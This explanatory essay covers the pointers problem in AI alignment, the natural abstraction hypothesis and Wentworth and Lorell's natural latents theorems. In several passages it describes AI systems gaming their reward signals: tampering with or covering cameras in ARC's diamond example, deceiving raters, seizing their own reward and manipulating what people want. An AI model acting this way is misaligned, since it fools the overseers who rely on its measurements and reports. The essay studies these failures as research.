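# Natural abstractions as anchors for pointing AI goals at things in the world

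## Why is it hard to aim an AI's goal at a thing rather than at a measurement of it?

The pointers problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Designers mostly want something to be true of the world, such as that a patient recovers or a bridge holds. But they can only train a system on measurements, such as sensor readings, labels or ratings, and a system that has learned to pursue a measurement can score well on it while the thing itself goes wrong. Part of the difficulty is practical, because a clever enough system can fool almost any instrument. The other part is conceptual, because it isn't obvious how to specify, in terms a machine could use, which thing in the world a human goal is about. One possible answer relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide variety of capable minds in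 the same world converge on the same abstractions, and so might share the concepts people use to state their goals.

### A diamond and a camera

Suppose a company wants an AI system to keep a diamond in a room. The training process cannot take the diamond as an input, so the engineers mount a camera and reward the system whenever the picture shows a diamond. The diamond is the referent of the goal, the thing in the world that the goal is about. The picture and the reward the engineers compute from it are signals, which are measurements or reports of the referent.

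The example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical alignment research. ARC uses it to study "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting a trained system to report what it has worked out about the world. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes several ways the cameras could still show a diamond after the real one is gone. A robber could tamper with the cameras, or swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. In principle, the robber could even leave a replica exact down to the position of each atom.

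A little probability shows why the gap can stay hidden for a long time. Write D for "the diamond is in the room" and C for "the camera shows a diamond". For any action *a* open to the system,

P(C | *a*) = P(C | D, *a*) · P(D | *a*) + P(C | not D, *a*) · P(not D | *a*).

If the camera is reliable whatever the system does, then P(C | D, *a*) is 1 and P(C | not D, *a*) is 0, so the right-hand side reduces to P(D | *a*). The action most likely to make the camera show a diamond is then also the one most likely to keep the diamond there. But suppose the system has an arm that can hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. If it does this, the camera shows a diamond whether or not there is one, so P(C | *a*) is 1 however small P(D | *a*) is. If guarding the diamond is difficult and hanging the photograph is easy, a system that maximizes P(C | *a*) will hang the photograph.

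Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, makes the same point in *Environmental goals* with the example of an apricot. A human presses a reward button on seeing an apricot on a plate, and as long as the agent can do little else, it can only earn the reward by putting a real apricot there. As the agent becomes able to do more, it gains easier ways to earn the reward, such as placing a television screen in front of the sensor. Yudkowsky concludes that a goal defined as a simple function of the agent's direct inputs will not scale to sufficiently advanced agents, and that the task is to point the agent at a hidden cause of its sense data.

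Adding more instruments may not solve the problem. Taylor et al. (2016) consider a system that has to put food in a room, with training data from a camera, a scale and a human observer. An object of the right weight that looks like a sandwich from where the camera and the human are will satisfy all three. The training data do not distinguish this object from real food, and Taylor et al. doubt that making sensors more elaborate will keep working as systems become highly capable. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) test for this problem in language models. They built four text datasets in which the measurements may all indicate success, and the task is to tell real successes from tampering. The overseers have a trusted set of cases whose actions they understand well enough to rule out tampering, but Roger et al. still saw much room for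 improvement on the task.

### What a system has inside it

A system that only reacted to pictures could not represent the difference between a diamond and a photograph of one. More capable systems have a world model, an internal model of how their surroundings work, which they use to predict and plan. In the vault example that opens ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), the world model forecasts what the cameras will see over the next hour, and a planner searches for actions whose forecast looks good to people. To forecast correctly, the model may well have to represent that someone has covered a lens, even though this never appears on screen.

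Whether the lens is covered would be a latent variable, a quantity in a world model that the system infers rather than observes directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the term relative to an agent and a decision. Whatever the agent has immediate access to is observable, and everything else is latent. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the planet stayed latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. If the engineers have only the camera feed, the diamond is latent for them too, so their reward cannot depend on it directly.

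A world model's ontology is the set of kinds of things it uses to describe the world. ARC contrasts two predictors that could forecast the same footage. One is very simple and has the diamond among its basic objects, while the other models physics in detail. In the detailed model, a diamond is one configuration of atoms, and the fact that it stays put is a complicated consequence of how photons reflect off stable patterns.

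In a neural network, none of this is labelled. The network encodes each input as a pattern of internal activity, called its representation of that input, and if it has a variable for the diamond, the variable is somewhere in that pattern. Researchers can look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from the representation. They collect representations of cases with and without a diamond, train the classifier to tell them apart, and test it on new cases. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, doesn't require choosing a concept in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each representation from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then check which inputs activate a feature, hoping to recognise a concept.

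Good behaviour doesn't guarantee that an agent has much of an internal variable for the thing its task is about. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) gives a clear example, using tiny simulated agents with a block-catching task in which a block's size and direction of movement both matter. The agents did not seem to need much categorical information about their environment beyond what their sensors delivered. They had only two hidden elements and two motors, so the result is weak evidence about large networks.

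### Wentworth's argument

The discussion so far assumes that the engineers know what they mean by "the diamond". In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) located the difficulty on the human side. He models a person as a textbook decision-maker whose world model is a causal graph, a set of variables X with arrows from causes to effects. The person assigns a utility *u*(X) to each way things might be and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Real people are messier, but the idealisation is useful because the trouble arises even for a perfect reasoner.

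Most of the variables that go into *u* are latent. People care about other people, trees and cars, but they infer all of these from photon counts at their eyes and vibrations at their ears.

People also care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates of them. Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn someone's preferences by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world about level with a similar one without a genocide. In other worlds, mass graves do appear, mostly in pictures of news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. A dislike of mass graves in the news fits this data, and a system that optimised for it would favour mass killings that stay out of sight.

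More data of the same kind would not close the gap, because some of what people value does not affect anything they do. For example, someone can care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet. Suppose that their utility is a sum of terms *f*(X₁) + *f*(X₂) + …, one for each stranger, and that a decision affects only X₃. A perfectly rational chooser compares *f*(X₃) across the options without calculating the other terms, so an observer learns nothing about those terms from the choice, even though the chooser still values them. Hindsight does not always help either. Wentworth's later notes on the essay describe a customer who pays for a name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If somebody removes the plaque just before launch, the customer may never find out that they did not get what they wanted.

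An AI can't always aim at the real value of a variable instead of the person's estimate of it, because the variable may have no real value. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI could do to help. In that case, the variable is part of the person's model but matches nothing outside it. Wentworth therefore calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. He defines the pointers problem as specifying which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

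Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures of the results would avoid the problem if those people were ideal reasoners with accurate models. Actual people cannot trace all the consequences of an action, and their models may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into their models at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Wentworth argues that this creates a dilemma. An AI that plans with the human's world model inherits its errors and predicts badly, but if the AI plans with its own, better model, the variables on which the human's values depend may not be defined there. In the vault example, the engineers' model has a variable for "the diamond" but leaves out the robber's tricks, while a planner that models every atom would foresee the tricks but might have no such variable.

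A reviewer replies beneath Wentworth's essay that, because people learn, it is better to credit them with a range of hypotheses about the world than with one fixed model. Each hypothesis has its own detailed states, and a map ι takes each detailed state *s* to a state in a coarser model, where the person's values are defined. The reward for *s* is then *r*(ι(*s*)), which has a value under every hypothesis. This makes valuing things in a wrong model seem much less paradoxical, as long as the coarse model is loose enough to fit whatever world people turn out to live in. How to give an AI such a utility function is, for the reviewer, a separate question.

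### Demski's versions of the problem

Wentworth took the problem's name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, found that readers of Wentworth's essay disagreed about its main point, and he separated five problems that they had been treating as one. He sees Goodhart's law behind all five, and states the law as the claim that an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimise.

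Demski uses "amplified values" for the problem that people lack the processing power to evaluate options properly, so somebody has to define what a more precise evaluation would be. The compressed pointer problem is that nobody can write human values out in full, so a designer needs a small amount of information that will direct a system to learn them. Identifiability concerns whether that learning could succeed. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that too many utility functions fit any record of behaviour, and that a preference for simple ones does not help, since a learner can easily end up with the right values but the sign reversed. (People do read one another's wants quite well, which suggests that they bring prior knowledge.) Even if these problems are solved, wireheading and manipulation remain dangers, because a system may seize control of its own reward or change what people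 want into something easier to supply.

Demski thinks Wentworth's essay is mainly about the remaining item, ontology mismatch, and he explains it using depression as an example. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition, while many psychologists regard it as a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. A model of five such phenomena can link each one to every other, which takes ten links, or it can posit one latent variable linked to each of the five. The shorter model is easier to store and run, which is reason enough to use it as a tool. But a person who uses it may also come to believe that depression exists in addition to the five phenomena, and want it gone. An AI that tracks all ten links and has no such variable could fall back on the human model and help less well, or it could try to convince people that their depression has lifted, which would be pursuing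 the signal again.

Wentworth suggested treating the two models as languages and looking for the most faithful translation. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation, and then he wants the system to fail gracefully rather than act on the least bad one. He starts instead from the person who needs help. A patient can believe that a psychiatrist with a Nobel prize for work on depression judges her condition better than she does, and people could come to trust an AI's estimate in the same way. They must believe that the AI's estimate is robustly correlated with the truth. Correlation with their own estimate would be the wrong target, because a system could achieve it by fooling them. This seems to be an improvement on translation, though people must still judge how well an estimate tracks something they cannot observe.

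Demski also had to strengthen his ghost example, because most believers who learned that there are no ghosts would stop trying to keep them happy and find a way to carry on. So he imagines someone whose reasons for honesty, for diligence and for not murdering relatives all depend on the happiness of ancestral ghosts. On learning the truth, this person might keep the values and drop the explanation, drop both, or try to work out which values the belief had warped, and might not trust their own first reaction. A commenter on Demski's essay answered that most of a person's motives do not depend on any one such variable, and that minds built like this are contrived. That is a fair objection about ghosts, but it is less reassuring about "person" or "happiness", because much more depends on those concepts.

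### The question for shared concepts

Aiming an AI's goal at a thing would be easier if the human's model and the AI's shared the relevant variables. ARC describes the core difficulty of its own problem as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Friedl and colleagues' theorems about honest AI assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment. They ask what it would mean, without that assumption, for an agent to honestly answer a question about a variable that maps to nothing in its world model.

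Wentworth takes hope from the example of trees. The pattern recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells an observer something about the next. Even an alien or an AI with a radically different world model could notice this, since the pattern's predictive power does not depend on who is predicting. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), an essay on this line of research, asks whether a human and a robot looking at the same tree would each pick it out as a thing, and whether they would be talking about the same thing if they discussed it. A goal can pass from a person to a machine only if the answer to both questions is yes for whatever the goal is about. The essay also criticises the mathematical work for returning to dogs, teacups and volumes of gas while very rarely addressing friendship or goodness. So the question is whether minds with different senses, training and purposes end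 up with the same variables because the world's structure favours them, and whether those variables include the things people care about.

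## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis claim, and how is it meant to fix a goal's referent?

Wentworth hypothesizes that the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are worth having. He uses "abstraction" to mean a summary that keeps only the information useful for predicting other things, including distant ones. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he claims that for most physical systems the information relevant far away is "much lower-dimensional than the system itself", and that these short summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. He calls them natural because he expects that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to use approximately the same" concepts.

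A gas in a sealed box is his standard example. Each collision between molecules multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of their velocities, so after a short time almost nothing the observer measured helps to predict what the gas will do. The exceptions are the total energy E, the number of molecules N and the volume V, which stay the same throughout. In symbols,

P(later state | everything measured at the start) ≈ P(later state | E, N, V).

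*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research programme, concludes that a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all do best to track these three quantities. *The Plan* (2023) acknowledges that an observer could do better with exact knowledge of the initial state and enough computing power to simulate every collision, but no real mind has either.

Without those limits, a system could predict a forest by simulating every molecule in it, with no concept of a tree. Real systems cannot pass that much information around, so Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that the ones that predict well will rely on natural abstractions for the foreseeable future.

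Wentworth also argues from how children learn words, in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Suppose a picture consists of *n* bits. There are 2ⁿ possible pictures and 2^(2ⁿ) ways to divide them into apples and everything else. Each labelled picture supplies at most one bit of information, so singling out one division by brute force would take about 2ⁿ labels. If *n* is a million, no child could learn the word "apple" this way, yet children learn it from one or two examples. They must already favour a small number of candidates for what a word might mean, and Wentworth suggests these are natural abstractions.

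This is good evidence that children and adults share a narrow set of candidates, but that set could come from the human brain rather than from the world. Wentworth concedes in the interview that a system could perform well without recognisable concepts, since it could encrypt its inputs, compute on what looks like noise and decrypt the result. He expects the additional structure needed for recognisable concepts to come from selection for solutions that still work after small changes to the data or to the system's own parameters.

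### The claims inside the hypothesis

Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts, which he called abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed his work, divided the hypothesis into more parts, and separated it from his mathematical account of what natural abstractions are. The separation is useful because the hypothesis could be right even if his account is wrong.

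The least controversial claim is that the world can be summarised well. For example, an engineer can treat a chip as a logical circuit and ignore its electrons. Wentworth's version is specifically about information that is relevant far away. He proposed to test it by simulating a realistic system in detail and measuring how much information about one part reaches distant parts. If a summary of that information needed almost as many numbers as the system has variables, this would count against his claim.

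A bolder claim is that many minds learn the same summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate it with a rotating gear. One system might track the gear's speed and another its temperature or mass, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom inside it. So minds may differ in what they attend to, as long as they all draw on the same small stock of information. Two capable systems that learned from the same environment but relied on information outside any common stock would be evidence against this. But "a wide variety" of minds is vague, and one commenter complained that a defender can dismiss any pair of systems that doesn't fit as an exception. Wentworth said in the interview that his mathematics did not yet address which agents the hypothesis covers. His working answer by 2023 was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which seems meant to include both brains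 and neural networks.

Wentworth also makes a stronger claim, that each environment has a roughly discrete set of natural abstractions. Suppose one mind tracks the gear's angular velocity ω and its temperature T. Another could track only the combination ω^α · T^β, and varying α and β slightly would produce an endless series of similar summaries. Wentworth claims that minds settle on ω and T, with at most a little ambiguity around each, rather than spreading out along such a series. People may divide snow into more or fewer kinds, but he expects each of the finer kinds to be unambiguous too. Finding many capable systems spread along such a series would count against discreteness, and critics also dispute the claim on other grounds. Discreteness matters for goals because a set of examples that can pick out one of a few well-separated concepts could fit a whole range of concepts if they shaded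 into one another.

The claim is that general-purpose minds can learn any natural abstraction once they meet the thing it describes, so a mind that merely lacks a concept is not a counterexample. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but acquires it within minutes of arriving somewhere snowy. A better counterexample to the idea that people's concepts are natural would be a concept that people rely on but a capable AI never forms despite ample exposure. Some critics suggest "love" and "humour". Wentworth allows that an AI with enough hardware might use abstractions too large to fit in a human brain. This exception matters little for goals, because aiming an AI at a diamond requires the AI to have the human concept, not people to have all of the AI's.

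Wentworth hoped to test these claims with an algorithm that he compares to a thermometer. It would measure an environment and output the abstractions there in a standard form. The final test would be to use it on the real world and see whether people recognised the results. Chan, Lang and Jenner were worried that there had been no major empirical test almost two years after he announced the project. Wentworth replied that he had run simple checks on small image networks, and that with the details he was still working out, it is hard to know whether one is measuring the right thing.

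The mathematical account is that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, which an observer could recover from many different parts of a system. An observer can tell how fast a whole gear is turning from any small patch of it, but cannot recover the velocity of one atom from a distant patch. Wentworth has been less confident of his formal definitions of redundancy than of most of his other claims, and his later work replaces them with natural latents, which are latent variables that satisfy exact conditions of mediation and redundancy. A concept that many minds share but that nobody could recover from any single part of the world would count against the account. As a commenter pointed out, the number three may be such a concept. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, nobody could tell that there are three things by examining only the rug.

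Another critic raised a problem that applies to the diamond. If natural abstractions keep only what is relevant far away, the abstraction of a diamond might include only that it is hard, dense and shiny. An AI that valued "diamond" might then fill the world with some cheaper material that has those properties but the wrong arrangement of atoms. Wentworth answered with the example of a tree's DNA. The sequence is hidden inside the tree, yet trees of the same species far apart carry roughly the same one because they inherited it from common ancestors. Biologists had a concept of the sequence well before they could read it. The same reasoning would seem to cover a diamond's carbon lattice, which repeats throughout the stone and in every other diamond. It helps less with the exact replica that ARC's robber might leave, because the replica would also be a diamond and the company wants the original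 back.

### From a shared concept to a fixed goal

Suppose the hypothesis is true of diamonds. The company still has some way to go before its system is guarding the diamond rather than the camera image, and each of the following has to hold:

1. The world contains a structure that matches the human concept.
2. The system represents that structure in its world model.
3. People can find the representation and tell what it stands for.
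4. The system's goal attaches to it, and not to a signal such as the camera image.
5. The goal stays attached while the system optimises hard and goes on learning.

The hypothesis covers whether the world has a structure that corresponds to a human concept and whether the AI's world model contains it. The first condition can fail on its own, as when someone cares about ghosts, which don't exist. Wentworth has said that whether a matching structure exists is only part of the pointers problem. Even if both conditions hold, that implies only that it should be possible in principle to construct a pointer to the structure, and nobody has one yet. He also distinguishes specifying what people want from building a system that follows the specification, so even a complete solution to the pointers problem would not by itself make an AI pursue the goal.

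A shared concept would still make a specification much shorter. If an AI had the concepts "feathers" and "bipedal" but not "human", a designer could try "featherless biped", as Plato is said to have done, but would then have to exclude plucked chickens and any other exceptions. If the AI's world model already contained "human", the designer would only have to refer to that concept.

Finding the concept inside a network is hard. *The Plan* of 2023 describes the task as a translation with two sides, since researchers need to know both which structures in the network carry its concepts and what those structures refer to, in terms that people will interpret correctly. Researchers have tried treating single neurons, or directions in the network's activity, as the units that carry concepts. These units often respond to several unrelated things, which Wentworth attributes to people choosing them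 for convenience instead of discovering them. The hypothesis gives researchers a reason to expect that structures matching human concepts exist, but it does not provide a method for finding them.

The hypothesis also offers some indirect help in keeping a goal attached to its referent as a system learns. A system that has learned more is in effect another mind in the same world, so if minds converge on the same concepts, its improved world model should still contain the concept of a diamond. But this only helps if the goal follows the concept from the old model into the new one. It also doesn't help if a system searching for extreme outcomes finds cases where its concept differs from the human one.

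### Alignment by default

In 2020 Wentworth described a way to point a system at a concept without anyone having to locate the concept, because ordinary training attaches the goal to it. The first stage trains a system purely to predict. Any model that predicts people well enough must in some sense contain their values, but nobody could aim at those values without knowing which parts of the model make them up. Wentworth calls this information the embedding. Researchers have already found simple embeddings for some concepts, such as networks in which a single neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few, responds to trees. He expected human values to have a simple embedding too, because he thought people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns.

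The next stage trains a second system on data about what people want, such as ratings, and gives it access to the first system. These data are only a proxy for what people value. But if they are noisy enough, the first system's model of human values will predict them well, and the second system may use that model. Wentworth describes this as using actual human values as a proxy for the designers' proxy.

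The danger is that the system learns to predict the raters instead. Suppose a model of the raters, including their mistakes, predicts each rating better than the values model by δ bits on average, but takes K more bits to specify. After *n* ratings it has saved *n*δ bits, so a learner that favours the shortest overall description will switch to it once *n* exceeds K/δ. The designers therefore need enough ratings to distinguish human values from everything else the system knows about, but fewer than K/δ. Wentworth warns that such a window may not exist. It will be especially narrow if the system has already learned how people rate things while learning to predict, because K is then small.

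He also thinks most of the objectives people would use are so poor that a little data would expose the difference. Designers could try many objectives and keep the systems that seemed to do what they wanted, but this selects for systems that look good, and he considers deception the most likely way for the route to fail. Nobody could be sure whether it had worked. If it did work, he thinks the result would be close to the best case, because a system with a basically correct model of human values could design its successor without passing on a distorted version of them.

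Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. If that happened, he estimated a 10–20% chance that later training would use the embedding. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, and he put the whole route's chance of working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

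In a later comment on someone else's summary of his work, he described the 70% differently, as his probability that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He would now give this at least 85%, but he was less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction. The claim he published in 2020 was about values themselves, so the 85% is not a higher estimate of the same claim. It also can't replace the 70% in the calculation, because the 10–20% estimate applies only if the system already has a model of values. A system could represent people, trees and diamonds without representing how much anyone wants them.

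### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes that researchers find the concept inthe AI and attach the goal to it themselves. This would require large advances in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. The proposal assumes that some version of the hypothesis holds and that the AI has an internal concept of a suitable target, which might be human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). It also assumes that the AI plans using a general-purpose search, a process that can take any goal as input and look for a way to achieve it. Researchers would identify the concept and the search process, then rewire the search so that its goal is the concept.

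He thinks this would completely remove the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its designers chose. They would still have to choose the objective. He expects them to compose it from the system's own concepts rather than find it ready-made, and he guesses that "user intention" is easier to express this way than "human values". They would probably also have to repeat the procedure during training, before a half-formed search had done any harm. He would not trust the procedure with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic. But the system also has to be competent enough to cope with ontology shifts, changes in its world model that replace the kinds of things in which its goal was stated, or the target may lose its meaning.

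*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) objects that even if a weak version of the hypothesis is true, an AI's concepts for the things people care about could be very fuzzy. Rewiring the search to aim at such a concept would leave the goal fuzzy too.

Most of the debate in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* is about whether capable systems will contain a search that someone could redirect. One commenter points out that a system able to do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If it compares ten, or even a million, most of the intelligence lies in how it came up with those plans, and changing how it chooses among them may achieve little. Another gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts are good only for winning, so someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible would have to replace those shortcuts.

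Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide wherever the start and exit are. He also thinks that people are retargetable in this sense, and mentions a man whose job required him to build a prototype of an office, ship books abroad by Christmas and find housing for 13 people at two days' notice. The first commenter eventually agreed that the method could work on a system that hands subproblems to its own search, if researchers changed only the top-level goal, but still expected real systems to be more specialised than that. They disagree about how AI systems will plan, and the natural abstraction hypothesis could be true without settling that question.

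At the end of 2025, Wentworth's plan was still to retarget the search. He regarded natural latents as a major foothold on the theory, and perhaps the only rigorous one so far. They reveal a good deal about what information a shared concept must contain, but much less about the form in which a mind would represent it. He described how trained networks represent the structure of their environment as a much more open question.

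## When is one mind's concept guaranteed to translate into another's?

Even extremely precise measurements of the gas in a sealed box soon stop helping an observer predict what the molecules will do. Suppose one observer knows every molecule's velocity to twenty decimal places, and each collision multiplies the error by ten. After about twenty collisions, that knowledge is useless. An observer with forty decimal places gets only another twenty collisions, which in ordinary air take a few billionths of a second. As *The Plan* explains, anyone who knows the three quantities that last (energy, number of molecules and volume) can then make no better prediction than the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for how velocities are spread among gas molecules.

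Wentworth generalised this in his Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let X₀ be the original message and X₁, X₂ and so on be what each player in turn hears. The information that Xₜ carries about X₀ can never increase along the line, because each player hears only the previous whisper. It can't fall below zero either, so it must level off. From then on, almost nothing more is lost, so whatever information about the original message remains must pass from player to player almost unchanged.

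For example, suppose the message is two random bits. Every player repeats one of them perfectly and gets the other wrong a tenth of the time. After one pass, the listener has 0.53 bits of information about the unreliable bit, and after ten passes less than 0.01. The reliable bit is still intact, like the energy of the gas.

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a full proof of the theorem in their 2023 review and pointed out that it describes only the limit of infinite distance. Somebody standing next to a gear can see how fast it is turning, but noise wipes out that information long before it could reach another galaxy. Most of the concepts people use, like the gear's speed, matter only over a limited range. The theorem also doesn't imply that the information that survives is a short summary. Wentworth had once called that claim basically proven, but he conceded to the reviewers that he had been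 overexcited.

### Two agents who predict alike

The Telephone Theorem describes what information survives in the world, but two minds could still organise that information differently. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known the problem that different models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have nothing in common inside. For example, suppose two thermometers in a room always show the same reading. One observer thinks both respond to air temperature. Another thinks the left-hand thermometer measures something and sends its reading to the other by radio. If they only read the thermometers, they will always predict the same readings, but only the first observer's model has a variable for air temperature.

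Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when translation is guaranteed despite this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same observations. The agents agree on how to divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂ (for example, two places or two times), and assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about anything else they observe. They also explain X₁ and X₂ with their own latent variables, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob, which could be completely different.

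Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's latent variable to account for the whole connection between the two parts. In symbols,

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

If a die has an unknown bias, the early rolls help predict the later ones only because they help reveal the bias. Someone who already knows the bias can't predict the later rolls any better by seeing the early ones, so we say the bias mediates between the rolls.

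Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be. That would mean that anyone who knew the value of Λ_B could work out the value of Λ_A. The extra condition she needs is redundancy: each part of the world, on its own, must be enough to work out the latent variable. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, since any patch that shows the bicycle's frame shows the colour. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent.

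Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A complete description of X₁ always mediates, because it leaves nothing about X₁ for X₂ to help predict. A constant is always redundant, because its value is known without looking at X₁ or X₂. Mediation therefore requires a latent variable to contain enough information to make X₁ and X₂ independent, while redundancy excludes any information that can't be recovered from each of them alone. The temperature of a gas satisfies both conditions for two well-separated chunks. Each chunk contains so many molecules that it gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and chaos makes the detailed states of the chunks almost independent given the temperature.

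### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem concerns two latent variables, Λ and Λ′, which may belong to different agents. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. An earlier essay, *Natural Latents: The Math*, compares Λ to a pipe connecting X₁ to X₂. All the information the two ends share has to pass through the pipe, so anything an observer can learn from each end separately must be in the pipe.

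The exact version has a short proof. Given any fixed value of Λ, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But redundancy makes both equal to Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself. A variable that is independent of itself can have only one value, so each value of Λ determines the value of Λ′.

In practice neither condition holds perfectly, so the theorem also needs to work with errors. Write H(Λ′ | X₁) for the average number of bits about Λ′ that are still missing for someone who knows X₁. Call this ε₁, and call the corresponding number for X₂ ε₂. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share when Λ is known. Then

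H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

If all three errors are small, someone who knows Λ is missing very little about Λ′.

Suppose Alice's latent variable is natural. Because it is redundant and Bob's latent variable mediates, Bob's determines hers. If Bob's is also natural, then by the same argument hers determines his, and the two variables can differ only in how they label the values, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

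Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that holds for every model Bob might have. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, roughly as the believer in radio thermometers does by treating the left-hand reading as the source of the other. So Alice's latent variable must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so hers must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these requirements are the redundancy condition, and her latent variable already had to satisfy mediation. Natural latents are therefore the only latent variables that have this guarantee.

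The converse depends on Bob being free to use raw observations as his concepts, so it is less restrictive than it might seem. Wentworth and Lorell say that their conditions are the most general "absent further constraints". If real minds rarely use raw observations this way, concepts that are not natural latents could still translate between them, but guaranteeing this would require specifying what real minds have in common and proving a different theorem.

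A corollary is that a natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell think this gives different minds a reason to converge. A system with limited memory that has to predict one part of the world from another would tend to store the smallest summary sufficient for the prediction. A system that has to work when any one input is missing would tend to rely on what it can recover from the others. This argument is plausible, but it is informal, so it carries less weight than the theorems.

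### A coin flipped two thousand times

Wentworth and Lorell work through one example in full. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she starts by thinking every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, she will almost certainly get the same answer both times.

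Here X₁ and X₂ are the two batches of flips, and Λ is the bias. The bias mediates exactly, so ε_med is 0. Λ′ is the majority result of the first batch, which determines it exactly, so ε₁ is also 0. The second batch usually, but not always, gives the same majority, and the resulting error ε₂, calculated with a short computer program, is 0.058 bits.

A rough check gives nearly the same number. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03. The majority result is therefore in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06 under Carol's starting assumptions. In those cases she is missing about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

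Wentworth and Lorell use the larger redundancy error for both batches, which gives a bound of 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the errors separately reduces the bound to 0.058 bits. Calculating H(Λ′ | Λ) directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is a little loose here. Since the majority result contains one bit, someone who thinks about the coin in terms of its exact bias can nearly always tell what Carol means by "the side it favours".

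Carol's majority result is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. Someone who knows only which side the coin favours can still learn from the first batch of flips what to expect in the second, since a coin that favours heads might land heads 55% of the time or 95%. The example shows a coarse concept translating into a finer one, but the reverse translation is not guaranteed.

### Two bits with no natural latent

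A much simpler system has no natural latent. Let X₁ be the result of a fair coin flip, and let X₂ be a report of it that is right 90% of the time.

Redundancy would require f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty. Every combination of the two bits sometimes occurs, so X₁ = 0 can occur with either value of X₂, and f₂ must give the same answer for both. By the same reasoning, f₁ must also be constant. The only exactly redundant variable is therefore a constant. The bits are not independent, so a constant does not mediate between them.

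Approximations don't do much better. Using X₁ itself as the latent variable makes mediation exact, but someone who sees only X₂ is missing

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

of it. Using a constant makes redundancy exact but leaves the bits sharing 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits that the latent variable doesn't explain. It is also possible to imagine a hidden coin that both bits copy, each with an error rate of about 5.3%. This reproduces the 90% agreement and mediates exactly, but someone who sees just one of the bits is missing about 0.30 bits of the hidden coin.

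| Candidate latent variable | Mediation error | Missing, given X₁ | Missing, given X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ itself | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden coin that both bits copy | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

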